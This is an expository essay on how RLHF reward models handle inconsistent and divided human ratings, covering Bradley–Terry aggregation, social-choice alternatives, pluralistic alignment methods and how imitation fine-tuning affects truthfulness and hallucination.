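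$$\text{consistency}_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_a(x,t_1) - r_a(x,t_2)| \le \tau\,\big]$$

$X$ is the set of repeated items, $r_a(x,t)$ is the rating of item $x$ at time $t$, and the bracket is 1 if the two ratings are within $\tau$ points of each other and 0 otherwise. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a $\tau$ of 15 points on a 100-point scale. For a choice between A and B, the two answers must match exactly, and guessing would produce a result near 0.5.

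In a rewording test, the rater sees a second version of an item with the same meaning, and in an order test, the two responses swap places. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret changes in ratings between repetitions as a sign of non-attitudes, changes with wording as a sign of constructed preferences, and changes with order as a sign that the rater is taking shortcuts. In their example, a basic check that repeats 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 rating job.

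Participants in PRISM sometimes sent the same message more than once and got the same reply. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-identical exchanges that one person had rated twice, and found scores at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). A check in their appendix gives 55%, but its roughly 44,000 pairs probably include different models' answers to the same message, which a rater could reasonably score differently. They then classified 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, response and model were all identical, judging 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artefacts and 1 a genuine preference. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, these proportions don't show how common each kind is in the whole dataset.

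For the rewording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged the prompts in three pairs to be equivalent. For these three pairs, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In each of the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt worse, but people rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher 8% of the time.

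These results are more informative than the overall inconsistency rate of 36% that Ghafouri and colleagues report for PluriHarms. That rate counts every gap of at least 15 points across all seven pairs as inconsistent. But in about 106 of the 240 gaps, the rater had given the worse prompt the higher score, as the researchers expected a consistent rater to do.

Inattention could explain some of the remaining inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content. The reactor prompts support this reply, since their average scores were 80 and 65, and careless errors alone would be unlikely to favour one wording so strongly. But a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, so the raters may have seen a real difference between the prompts.

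*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests the comparisons used in RLHF more directly. Ten people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases, including 74% of those where they had first called it "much better" and 59% of those where they had called it "slightly better". Ten people are too few for precise estimates, and some may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Still, the result suggests that some of the disagreement between raters comes from individuals whose own judgments would change if they were asked again.

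Ghafouri and colleagues did not run the order test on either dataset. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a small test that combined reversed order with a delay, but its annotators judged how similar two responses were, not which was better. They gave the same score on a five-point scale in 16 of 24 cases, and their scores changed by 0.33 points on average. People may be more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them.

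### Leaving out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether inconsistent raters change the overall verdict on a prompt. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of their scores drawn at random}}$$

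A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the theme, while a ratio of 1 means their scores vary as much as a random selection would. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100.

Their appendix supports smaller effects. The 13-point difference is between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. To test the labels, they repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict. Compared with draws from all raters, draws from the more consistent half flipped the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Draws from the less consistent half flipped it on 11 prompts, or 7%, and only the sum of the two comes close to 18.6%.

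The more consistent raters judged the prompts to be more harmful, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency is not just random noise that averages out. But a high ratio may also reflect careful rating. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should score a mild prompt about self-harm differently from a severe one, while someone who condemns every mention of the subject will have a lower ratio. Removing raters with high ratios could therefore remove people who make finer distinctions, along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether such filtering would improve a reward model is an open question.

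### Whether a weak preference is still usable

Training on unstable ratings can be defensible, because a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts can be seen as weakly preferring A. Ghafouri and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument and agree that it is often right for constructed preferences, where the rater weighs legitimate considerations differently each time. They reply that it does not apply to ratings with no preference behind them, or to choices that depend on something the model should not learn, such as wording or position. For example, a rater who always picks the first response would also choose A 75% of the time if A came first that often.

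The three-day retest shows how hard it is to tell a weak preference from none. If each person had a weak preference on every pair and followed it 80% of the time, they would make the same choice twice in 68% of cases ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). The result would be the same if they had a fixed preference on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest ($0.36 + 0.64/2$). A third session wouldn't distinguish the two cases, since in both people would make the same choice all three times on 52% of the pairs. For training, the difference may matter less than Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, because random choices cancel out over enough comparisons. A shared bias towards certain wording remains however many comparisons are collected.

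Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many RLHF comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, particularly when one response is clearly better. For example, a rater who knows that the toxin in rice survives reheating will pick the same answer each time. They expect preferences to be less stable on unfamiliar questions and questions of value. Their 44 PRISM cases are weak evidence for this, since 26 involved small talk or factual questions and only 4 involved contested values, although people probably repeat greetings word for word more often than political questions, which could explain the imbalance. The retest supports their concession better, because people repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones. Developers who reduce ratings to "A" or "B" discard information about how strong each preference was.

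## What the reward model does with disagreement

A standard reward model gives each response one score, no matter how much the raters disagree. Developers rarely decide explicitly how the score should account for disagreement. The formula used to fit the model determines that, as two small examples show.

### From a 60/40 split to a 98% policy

Suppose 100 raters compare two responses, and 60 choose A. The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices best when its predicted probability equals the observed share, so $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.6$, which gives

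$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

Reinforcement learning then acts on this gap. If the starting model finds A and B equally likely, the optimal policy's odds are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the policy gives A 60% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.5$, 69%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A over B are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the policy gives A 98% of the time. Forty of the 100 raters preferred B, but users will see it about once in 59 answers.

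Many developers discard the 60/40 split even earlier, by taking a majority vote on each pair before training, which Zhang and colleagues describe as standard. The pair then enters the data as a win for A, as if all 100 raters had chosen A.

Training on every label preserves the split but not the reason for it. The same gap of 0.41 would result if 60 raters firmly wanted A and 40 firmly wanted B, if every rater leaned slightly towards A and chose it 60% of the time, or if 20 raters firmly wanted A and the other 80 answered at random. A policy that nearly always gives A lets down 40 people in the first case and hardly anyone in the third.

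Developers could raise $\beta$ so that the policy still sometimes produces B, but this would affect every prompt. Suppose 60% of raters correctly reject the advice to reheat the leftover rice. With $\beta = 1$ and even starting odds, the trained policy would still give that advice to 40% of users. A 60/40 split produces the same score gap whether it comes from taste or ignorance, although a developer would want to treat the two cases very differently.

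### Three responses and the Borda count

With three responses, the fitted scores can even contradict the majority. Suppose 55% of raters rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to each of the others, but the fitted scores can still put B first because every rater prefers B to C.

| Response | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
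|---|---|---|
| A | 55% against B, 55% against C | 0.55 |
| B | 45% against A, 100% against C | 0.725 |
| C | 45% against A, 0% against B | 0.225 |

If developers sample all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit makes each response's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins, so the scores follow the order of the last column. B scores about 0.53 points above A, and C scores about 0.99 below A. The reward model therefore predicts that 63% of raters prefer B to A, but only 45% do. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, the policy gives B more than 99% of the time.

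*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this happens in general. Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally sampled pairs and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. Actual training only approximates these conditions, so the resulting reward model may depart from the Borda order.

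A developer looking for a compromise might well put B first, because B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 45% of raters. But B leads A only when C, which every rater considers worse than B, is included. Without C, A wins by 55 to 45. In RLHF, the alternatives are usually whatever the starting model wrote, so weak responses can change the order of the good ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If all of A's supporters in the example falsely rank C above B, B's average falls from 0.725 to 0.45 and A comes first. An organised group might achieve a lot this way on a product that learns from its users' ratings, though one paid contractor among many could do little.

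### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the date, the instructions the rater was following, and random lapses of judgement. The reward model must average over all of these because its only inputs are the prompt and the response.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers come from wealthier families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to 80% of customers, worth −1 to each, and is worth 20 to each of the remaining 20%. Its average value is 3.2 per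 customer, but it loses 80% of its comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39 points below the alternative.

A response's Borda count is its average percentile across raters, where its percentile for each rater is the share of all responses that the rater values less. This differs from averaging the values themselves because a percentile can't exceed 100, however much a low-income student needs the grant, so extreme values count for less. That can be an advantage, since a few people with very strong preferences could control a system that gave those preferences full weight.

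Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores follow the order of average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. This condition is plausible for slips of attention, but not for the Pell Grant example, where the variation is concentrated on one piece of content. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

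One experiment used a public dataset in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others had judged which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both sets of labels together has no information about which question each rater was answering. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

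| Labels used for training | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A reward model trained on the pooled labels favoured the harmful answer in a quarter of cases, because detailed instructions for something dangerous are, in a sense, helpful. A model trained on the harmlessness labels alone almost never did this, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. The researchers did not train chatbots on these scores, so the percentages don't measure how a finished system would behave.

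### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models score two responses closer together when raters disagree about them. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B, one set on majority verdicts and another on every individual label, and tested them on 500 unseen pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One model learned from HelpSteer2's combined ratings to predict scores from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 points when raters had significantly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 points when most raters had called a tie. The model could therefore produce small gaps, but it didn't do so for divisive pairs.

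They also measured how well the size of the gap identifies divided pairs, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a random strongly divided pair scores as more divisive than a random agreed pair, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For Bradley–Terry models trained on every label, the AUROC was 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2. Both are slightly worse than guessing, so the gap was, if anything, a little larger for divided pairs.

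In principle, training on every label should produce a gap of 0.41 for a 60/40 split. A likely explanation for the different result here is that the model has the raters' labels only during training. For a new pair, it has to predict from the text alone whether people would disagree, and a single score per response cannot distinguish a divisive response from a mediocre one.

Replacing the raters with a language model does not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues used a language model to compare the MultiPref responses, it named a winner for 73.1% of the pairs on which raters agreed and 76.0% of those on which they strongly disagreed. When raters were divided and one response complied with a request while the other refused, the model picked the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. In another test, on ambiguous requests, it gave an average of 8.48 out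 of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked the user what they meant. Both policies are reasonable, but a developer who chose to have a model ask would get lower scores.

### Predicting a range of scores

A reward model can instead predict a range of scores for each response. In one of the designs by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that A beats B becomes

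$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If some raters love a response and others hate it, its comparisons come out inconsistently, and the model can fit them better by giving it a large $\sigma$. A second design assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

Zhang and colleagues adapted both designs to data with several ratings per pair. Their mean-and-variance model learns how many raters called a tie, a slight preference or a significant one, whereas the earlier version learned only which response won. On MultiPref, its AUROC for telling divided pairs from agreed ones was 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority verdicts, and it predicted the raters' choices equally well. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts the share of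 raters giving each score from 1 to 5 raised the AUROC from 0.489 to 0.648, but its accuracy was about two percentage points lower than that of the best Bradley–Terry model. A model with an AUROC of 0.615 still puts a divided pair and an agreed one in the wrong order 38% of the time.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies the idea to a reward model that gives a probability to every rating on a fixed scale. The paper argues that such a model can represent two camps of raters as two separate peaks, which a Bradley–Terry score cannot do. The model does well in the main experiments, but these measure accuracy on standard reward-model benchmarks, so they don't show whether the peaks correspond to actual camps.

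Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so a reward model that gives a range of scores also needs a rule for reducing that range to one score. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive examples from training or handling them specially. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a cautious rule, which scores each response by the bottom 1% of its range. For the design with fixed score levels, this reduced the share of jailbreaks in which the harmful answer scored higher, from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The rule suits safety, where a response that some raters consider terrible deserves suspicion, but it suits creative writing poorly, because it would score a nonsense poem that half the raters adore below one that nobody minds.

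### Protecting the group that fares worst

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each group of raters. Developers often don't know who belongs to which group, so the method begins with a guess. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The policy then maximises the reward of whichever group $u$ is doing worst:

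$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

At each step of training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy in that group's favour.

To show why this might be needed, they had GPT-4 play two groups of raters with different tastes and trained a single reward model on their combined choices. When the groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy rose to 72% for that group and fell to 42% for the second, which is worse than guessing and means the model more often favored the responses the second group had rejected.

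The max-min policy did better for the smaller group. In one comparison, GPT-4, judging by the minority's taste, preferred its answers to the original model's 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a policy trained on the ten-to-one mixture. There were only 50 test prompts, but the minority gained about 10 points or more in all three pairs of groups tested, with no loss to the majority.

That last result probably depends on the groups' tastes being compatible. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. When two groups want opposite things, one can gain only if the other loses. If each group values its preferred response at 1 and the other at 0, and there is no KL penalty, the max-min policy gives each response half the time, whether the groups split 60/40 or 99/1. It protects even a very small minority,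 but gives no weight to how many people each choice affects.

The method also requires developers to compare satisfaction between groups. A group's comparisons determine only the differences between its scores, so which group is "worst off" depends on where the developer sets zero for each group. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a less resource-intensive way to combine preferences, describes max-min training as unstable because it has to balance competing aims, and as resource-intensive because it needs several reward models. Real raters also may not divide into two groups as neatly as the raters GPT-4 simulated.

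### Voting rules with guarantees

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, starts from properties that a fair rule should have and looks for rules that satisfy them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two such properties to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response must score higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores must produce that ranking. Bradley–Terry violates the second property in the example with 55% and 45%, because it puts B first even though the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair.

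Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry can break both rules when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is when developers train only the last layer of a reward model. A version of their construction shows how the model can reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose the only features are detail and warmth. Response a has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, b has 1 of each, and c has neither. Sixty per cent of raters rank them a, b, c, and 40% rank them c, b, a. The best fit gives about 0.27 points per unit of detail and nothing for warmth. Now add close copies of all three, including a copy of c that is very slightly less detailed and very slightly warmer. The majority prefers this copy to c because it cares a lot about warmth, and the minority prefers it because it wants less detail. But the reward model scores the copy below c, because it gives points for detail and none for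 warmth.

As an alternative, they propose a rule based on a response's Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by majority vote. The rule takes the responses that some set of feature weights could put first without contradicting a unanimous preference, and ranks first the one with the highest Copeland score. It then fills second place and each later place in the same way. The rule satisfies both properties and always puts a response first if more than half the raters rank it first. In the example with 55% and 45%, it puts A back in first place.

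The rule doesn't account for A being the last choice of 45% of raters, because it treats a majority of 51% the same as one of 99%. It also requires knowing which response most raters prefer in each pair, but most datasets contain only a few ratings per pair. The rule produces only a ranking, and the policy formula depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so a developer would have to choose those gaps separately. Ge and colleagues emphasise that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform existing methods. The failure of Pareto optimality may also matter less for reward models that can adjust their features, because earlier work they cite found that Bradley–Terry satisfies Pareto optimality when the scores are unrestricted.

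*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) extends this approach with a procedure for finding scores that meet both properties and also rank first any response that beats every other by majority vote. When majorities form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no ranking can satisfy all three, so the procedure drops some majority preferences to break the cycle, but never a unanimous one. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that most research connecting social choice with alignment still treats the options as unstructured, with no measure of how far apart they are. That is a serious simplification for language models, which can produce endless near-copies of the same answer.

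No rule for combining raters' preferences has every desirable property, so choosing one is partly a decision about values. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that social choice should guide how developers handle diverse feedback, and Chua and colleagues cite them for the view that combining preferences is never neutral. Using Bradley–Terry is also partly a decision about values, even if the developer adopted it only because it was standard.

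### Different answers for different users

Personalisation avoids settling disagreements by vote. If 60% of users want A and 40% want B, a model that can distinguish the two groups can satisfy both. Developers could train a separate reward model for each group, or give the reward model information about the user as an extra input, which makes some of the hidden context visible. This would suit disagreements over length, as in the question about necklaces.

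A reward model tailored to each user has to learn what that user wants, usually from very few ratings, and demographic groups are a poor substitute for individual ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged responses to prompts about gender. They trained models on the ratings of one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. These differences are statistically clear but small. Chance-corrected agreement within each group was also low, at 0.33 to 0.44, so knowing that a user is a conservative or a woman does little to predict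 which response they would choose.

Evidence on personalising reward models for individuals is weaker than it may appear. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work on reward models for diverse users, including personalised models, relied on simulated disagreements based on tastes that the researchers had defined. Successful personalisation can also cause problems, because a model that learns that someone likes reassurance may tell them that something is fine when it isn't.

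### Keeping disagreement in the training data

Keeping ratings on which raters disagree may help, even with a standard training method. Ali and colleagues trained seven small models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on the same toxicity ratings combined in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for toxicity.

| Treatment of divided ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
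| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only cases of full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting, and Ali and colleagues conclude that including more views improved safety instead of competing with it. The amount of data probably explains part of the result, since raters disagreed in 85% of cases and insisting on full agreement would discard most of the dataset. The amount of data is less likely to explain why averaging did so well, because averaging also leaves just one label per response. But if one of three raters finds a response very toxic, that rating still shifts the average, whereas it is lost in a majority vote. The rating format had a similar effect, with a five-point scale reducing toxicity by 0.242 and a two-point scale by 0.198.

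There was a trade-off between aims. Training on toxicity alone lowered toxicity by 0.243, but training on toxicity and emotional awareness together lowered it by only 0.159. The combined training raised emotional awareness by 0.084, not significantly more than the 0.068 from training on toxicity alone, so about a third of the safety gain was lost for no clear benefit. These results concern the models' toxicity on prompts about gender. They don't show that people in the minority got answers they preferred, and each model still had to follow a single set of preferences.

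Chua and colleagues object to training toward a single target. A response can score low because it is wrong, or because it is acceptable but slightly less popular than another, and the score doesn't show which. Forced choices also hide the difference, because they always produce a winner. Recruiting more raters, or more varied ones, wouldn't fix this if developers still averaged the ratings. Chua and colleagues want training to preserve the whole set of acceptable responses, such as both 1957 and 1963 as dates for Malaysia's independence.

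In Chua and colleagues' data, response A was the single winner on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14. Counting every response that at least two of the three raters accepted gives nearly even totals of 79, 80 and 73. This contrast overstates how much the single target distorts opinion, because 44 of the 107 prompts had a tie for first place, and much of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties. Whatever the counts, a reward model fitted to comparisons has no threshold for "good enough", and optimisation with a small $\beta$ will concentrate on one of two equally acceptable answers if its score is even slightly higher. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model or propose an algorithm, so how to preserve the set of acceptable answers in practice remains open.

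### Where a single standard makes sense

All these alternatives assume that the minority's preference deserves weight, but on questions of fact that preference may be a mistake. Ge and colleagues note that fitting one set of scores to everyone's choices belongs to a tradition in which people make noisy estimates of the same truth and the goal is to recover it. They object to using this method where people have different values.

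When a question has a correct answer, amplifying the majority's view helps. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of recognising the correct answer, a majority vote of three raters will be right 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98% of the time. Turning a 60/40 split into a policy that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time is then roughly what a developer should want. But if 40% of raters mistakenly believed that reheating makes the rice safe, and max-min training treated them as a group, it would train the policy to satisfy them too.

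The calculation fails if raters share a misconception. If 60% of them believe that reheating is enough, more votes and more optimisation only make the wrong answer more certain. Anyone who wants one standard on facts should therefore check the answer with experts, sources or a program, and count votes only when nothing better is available.

An unnecessary safety warning wastes a few seconds of a user's time, while bad advice may seriously hurt someone who follows it, and comparisons don't record this difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues' results suggest keeping safety labels separate from helpfulness labels, since the reward model trained on both favoured the harmful answer almost seven times as often as the one trained on harmlessness alone. They mention training two separate models and combining them explicitly, which requires the developer to state how much helpfulness to give up for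 safety. When the labels are pooled, the number of each kind determines this tradeoff.

Someone still has to set the single standard. In DICES, the majority of raters often disagreed with the safety expert, and in Ali and colleagues' data, men found the same responses less toxic than women did. Raters may agree that a model shouldn't cause harm and still disagree about what counts as harm. Questions that look factual can also require a choice, such as which of two dates to give for Malaysia's independence. The best response to that question probably gives both dates and explains the difference, but a reward model can favour it only if the policy writes it.

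## Copying human text without the knowledge behind it

What a policy can write depends largely on the text it has learned to imitate. Pre-training on a huge collection of documents and supervised fine-tuning on example responses both reward the model for assigning a high probability to words that somebody else wrote. For a prompt $x$ and a response made up of the words $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

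$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A word adds less to the loss when the model assigns it a higher probability, given the prompt and the words before it. *HEAL* (2026) uses the same formula to train models on worked solutions, with one sum for the reasoning and another for the answer. The formula does not measure whether the response is true or how its author arrived at it.

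### One expert answer

Suppose a food scientist answers the question about leftover rice: "No, throw it away. Cooked rice can carry *Bacillus cereus*, whose toxin survives reheating. Next time, put leftovers in the fridge within an hour." Suppose also that the model gives the bacterium's name a probability of 1% and each of the other 22 words a probability of 50%. If it learns how such answers are usually written and raises those 22 probabilities to 80%, its loss falls by 10.3. Raising the name's probability to 100% would reduce the loss by only 4.6.

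The style a model learns from one example also helps it with others. A response about a tax form or a sprained ankle may also open with a verdict, give a reason and end with advice, so thousands of examples teach that pattern, while perhaps only one mentions *Bacillus cereus*.

The formula also shows why this kind of training, as Stiennon and colleagues observed, doesn't distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym. If the model gives "survives" a probability of 10% because it predicts that reheating destroys the toxin, this adds 2.3 to the loss. If it gives "fridge" a probability of 10% because it predicts "refrigerator", this adds the same amount.

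The scientist may have looked something up, or considered a different answer and rejected it. None of this appears in the 24 words, so the model can't copy it. Imitation can still teach facts, because knowing about food poisoning helps a model predict text about it. But teaching facts this way takes many more examples than teaching tone, which takes only a few thousand.

### Copied falsehoods and copied style

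People write down their misconceptions too. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given a model's training text. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health and law. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror," which is true but uninformative, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

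The 58% is a poor guide to ordinary use because, for 437 of the questions, Lin and colleagues tested candidates on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. This also makes the comparison with smaller versions of GPT-3 unfair, but they found the same trend in other families of models, which they had not used to select questions. Small models could have seemed truthful by saying very little, since "no comment" counted as truthful, but larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version. On similarly worded questions that involved no misconception, larger models did better. These results are good evidence that the models were repeating what people say.

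The models in the main experiments were not trained on human feedback. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that RLHF and similar methods make models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions less often, so the 2021 scores are now of historical interest.

By 2023, developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Their main dataset contained about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, plus tens of thousands of other ChatGPT answers. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation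 model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

The models did much worse on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, where ChatGPT scored 31%:

| Text used for fine-tuning | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

Training on broad conversations made the models less accurate, and more of this data didn't help. The training did change their style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81% of the time, close to the 83% rate for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

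In one example, a user asked how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. ChatGPT's answer had an overview, a list and a summary, and was mostly correct. The imitation model's answer had the same layout but included the false claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. Standard REINFORCE has no critic. A crowd worker who has never studied reinforcement learning could easily prefer either answer.

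The fall in accuracy probably overstates how much knowledge the models lost. Natural Questions counts only answers that exactly match the expected text, so a model that has learned to chat may lose points for format. Gudibande and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. The gains from targeted training may likewise partly reflect learning to give short answers. There is stronger evidence that broad imitation added little knowledge, since scores for general knowledge and programming did not rise either. Using a larger base model raised these scores more than adding imitation data did.

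### Demonstrations that go beyond the model's knowledge

An expert answer could fail to teach a model its facts and also train the model to guess confidently. The food scientist knows about *Bacillus cereus*, but the model may not have learned about it. Training still rewards the model for confidently naming a specific bacterium, so it may learn to answer other questions the same way when it lacks the information. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk. Conversely, if a contractor writes "I'm not sure" about something the model has learned, training encourages it to withhold the answer. Both problems arise because the confidence in each example depends on the writer's knowledge, which the model has no access to.

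Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument with simple questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They first checked which questions their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already answer. They asked it each question 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. About 36% of the facts were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

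The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all and had become less accurate on other questions. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship as

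$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as shares of the training set. In a set that is half unknown, learning all the unknown facts should therefore cost about 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy actually fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. The effect was smaller on types of question that were absent from training, but it was still there.

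Replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know" prevented this decline. At the earlier stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to 36%, because the model had learned to say "I don't know" to some questions it would have answered correctly.

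These results support the claim that new facts in fine-tuning can cause errors, but they give weaker support for the proposed reason. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a habit of giving answers it has no basis for. But when they trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on questions the model had previously answered reliably fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% at the end of training. A habit of guessing shouldn't make the model worse at questions it can already answer. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes such errors to forgetting, which fits this result better.

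Some evidence also points to a learned habit. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work which found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions the way their training examples did. The success of "I don't know" labels fits this explanation. Both mechanisms may contribute. Gekhman and colleagues studied only one model and short factual questions, so their percentages may not apply to long chatbot answers.

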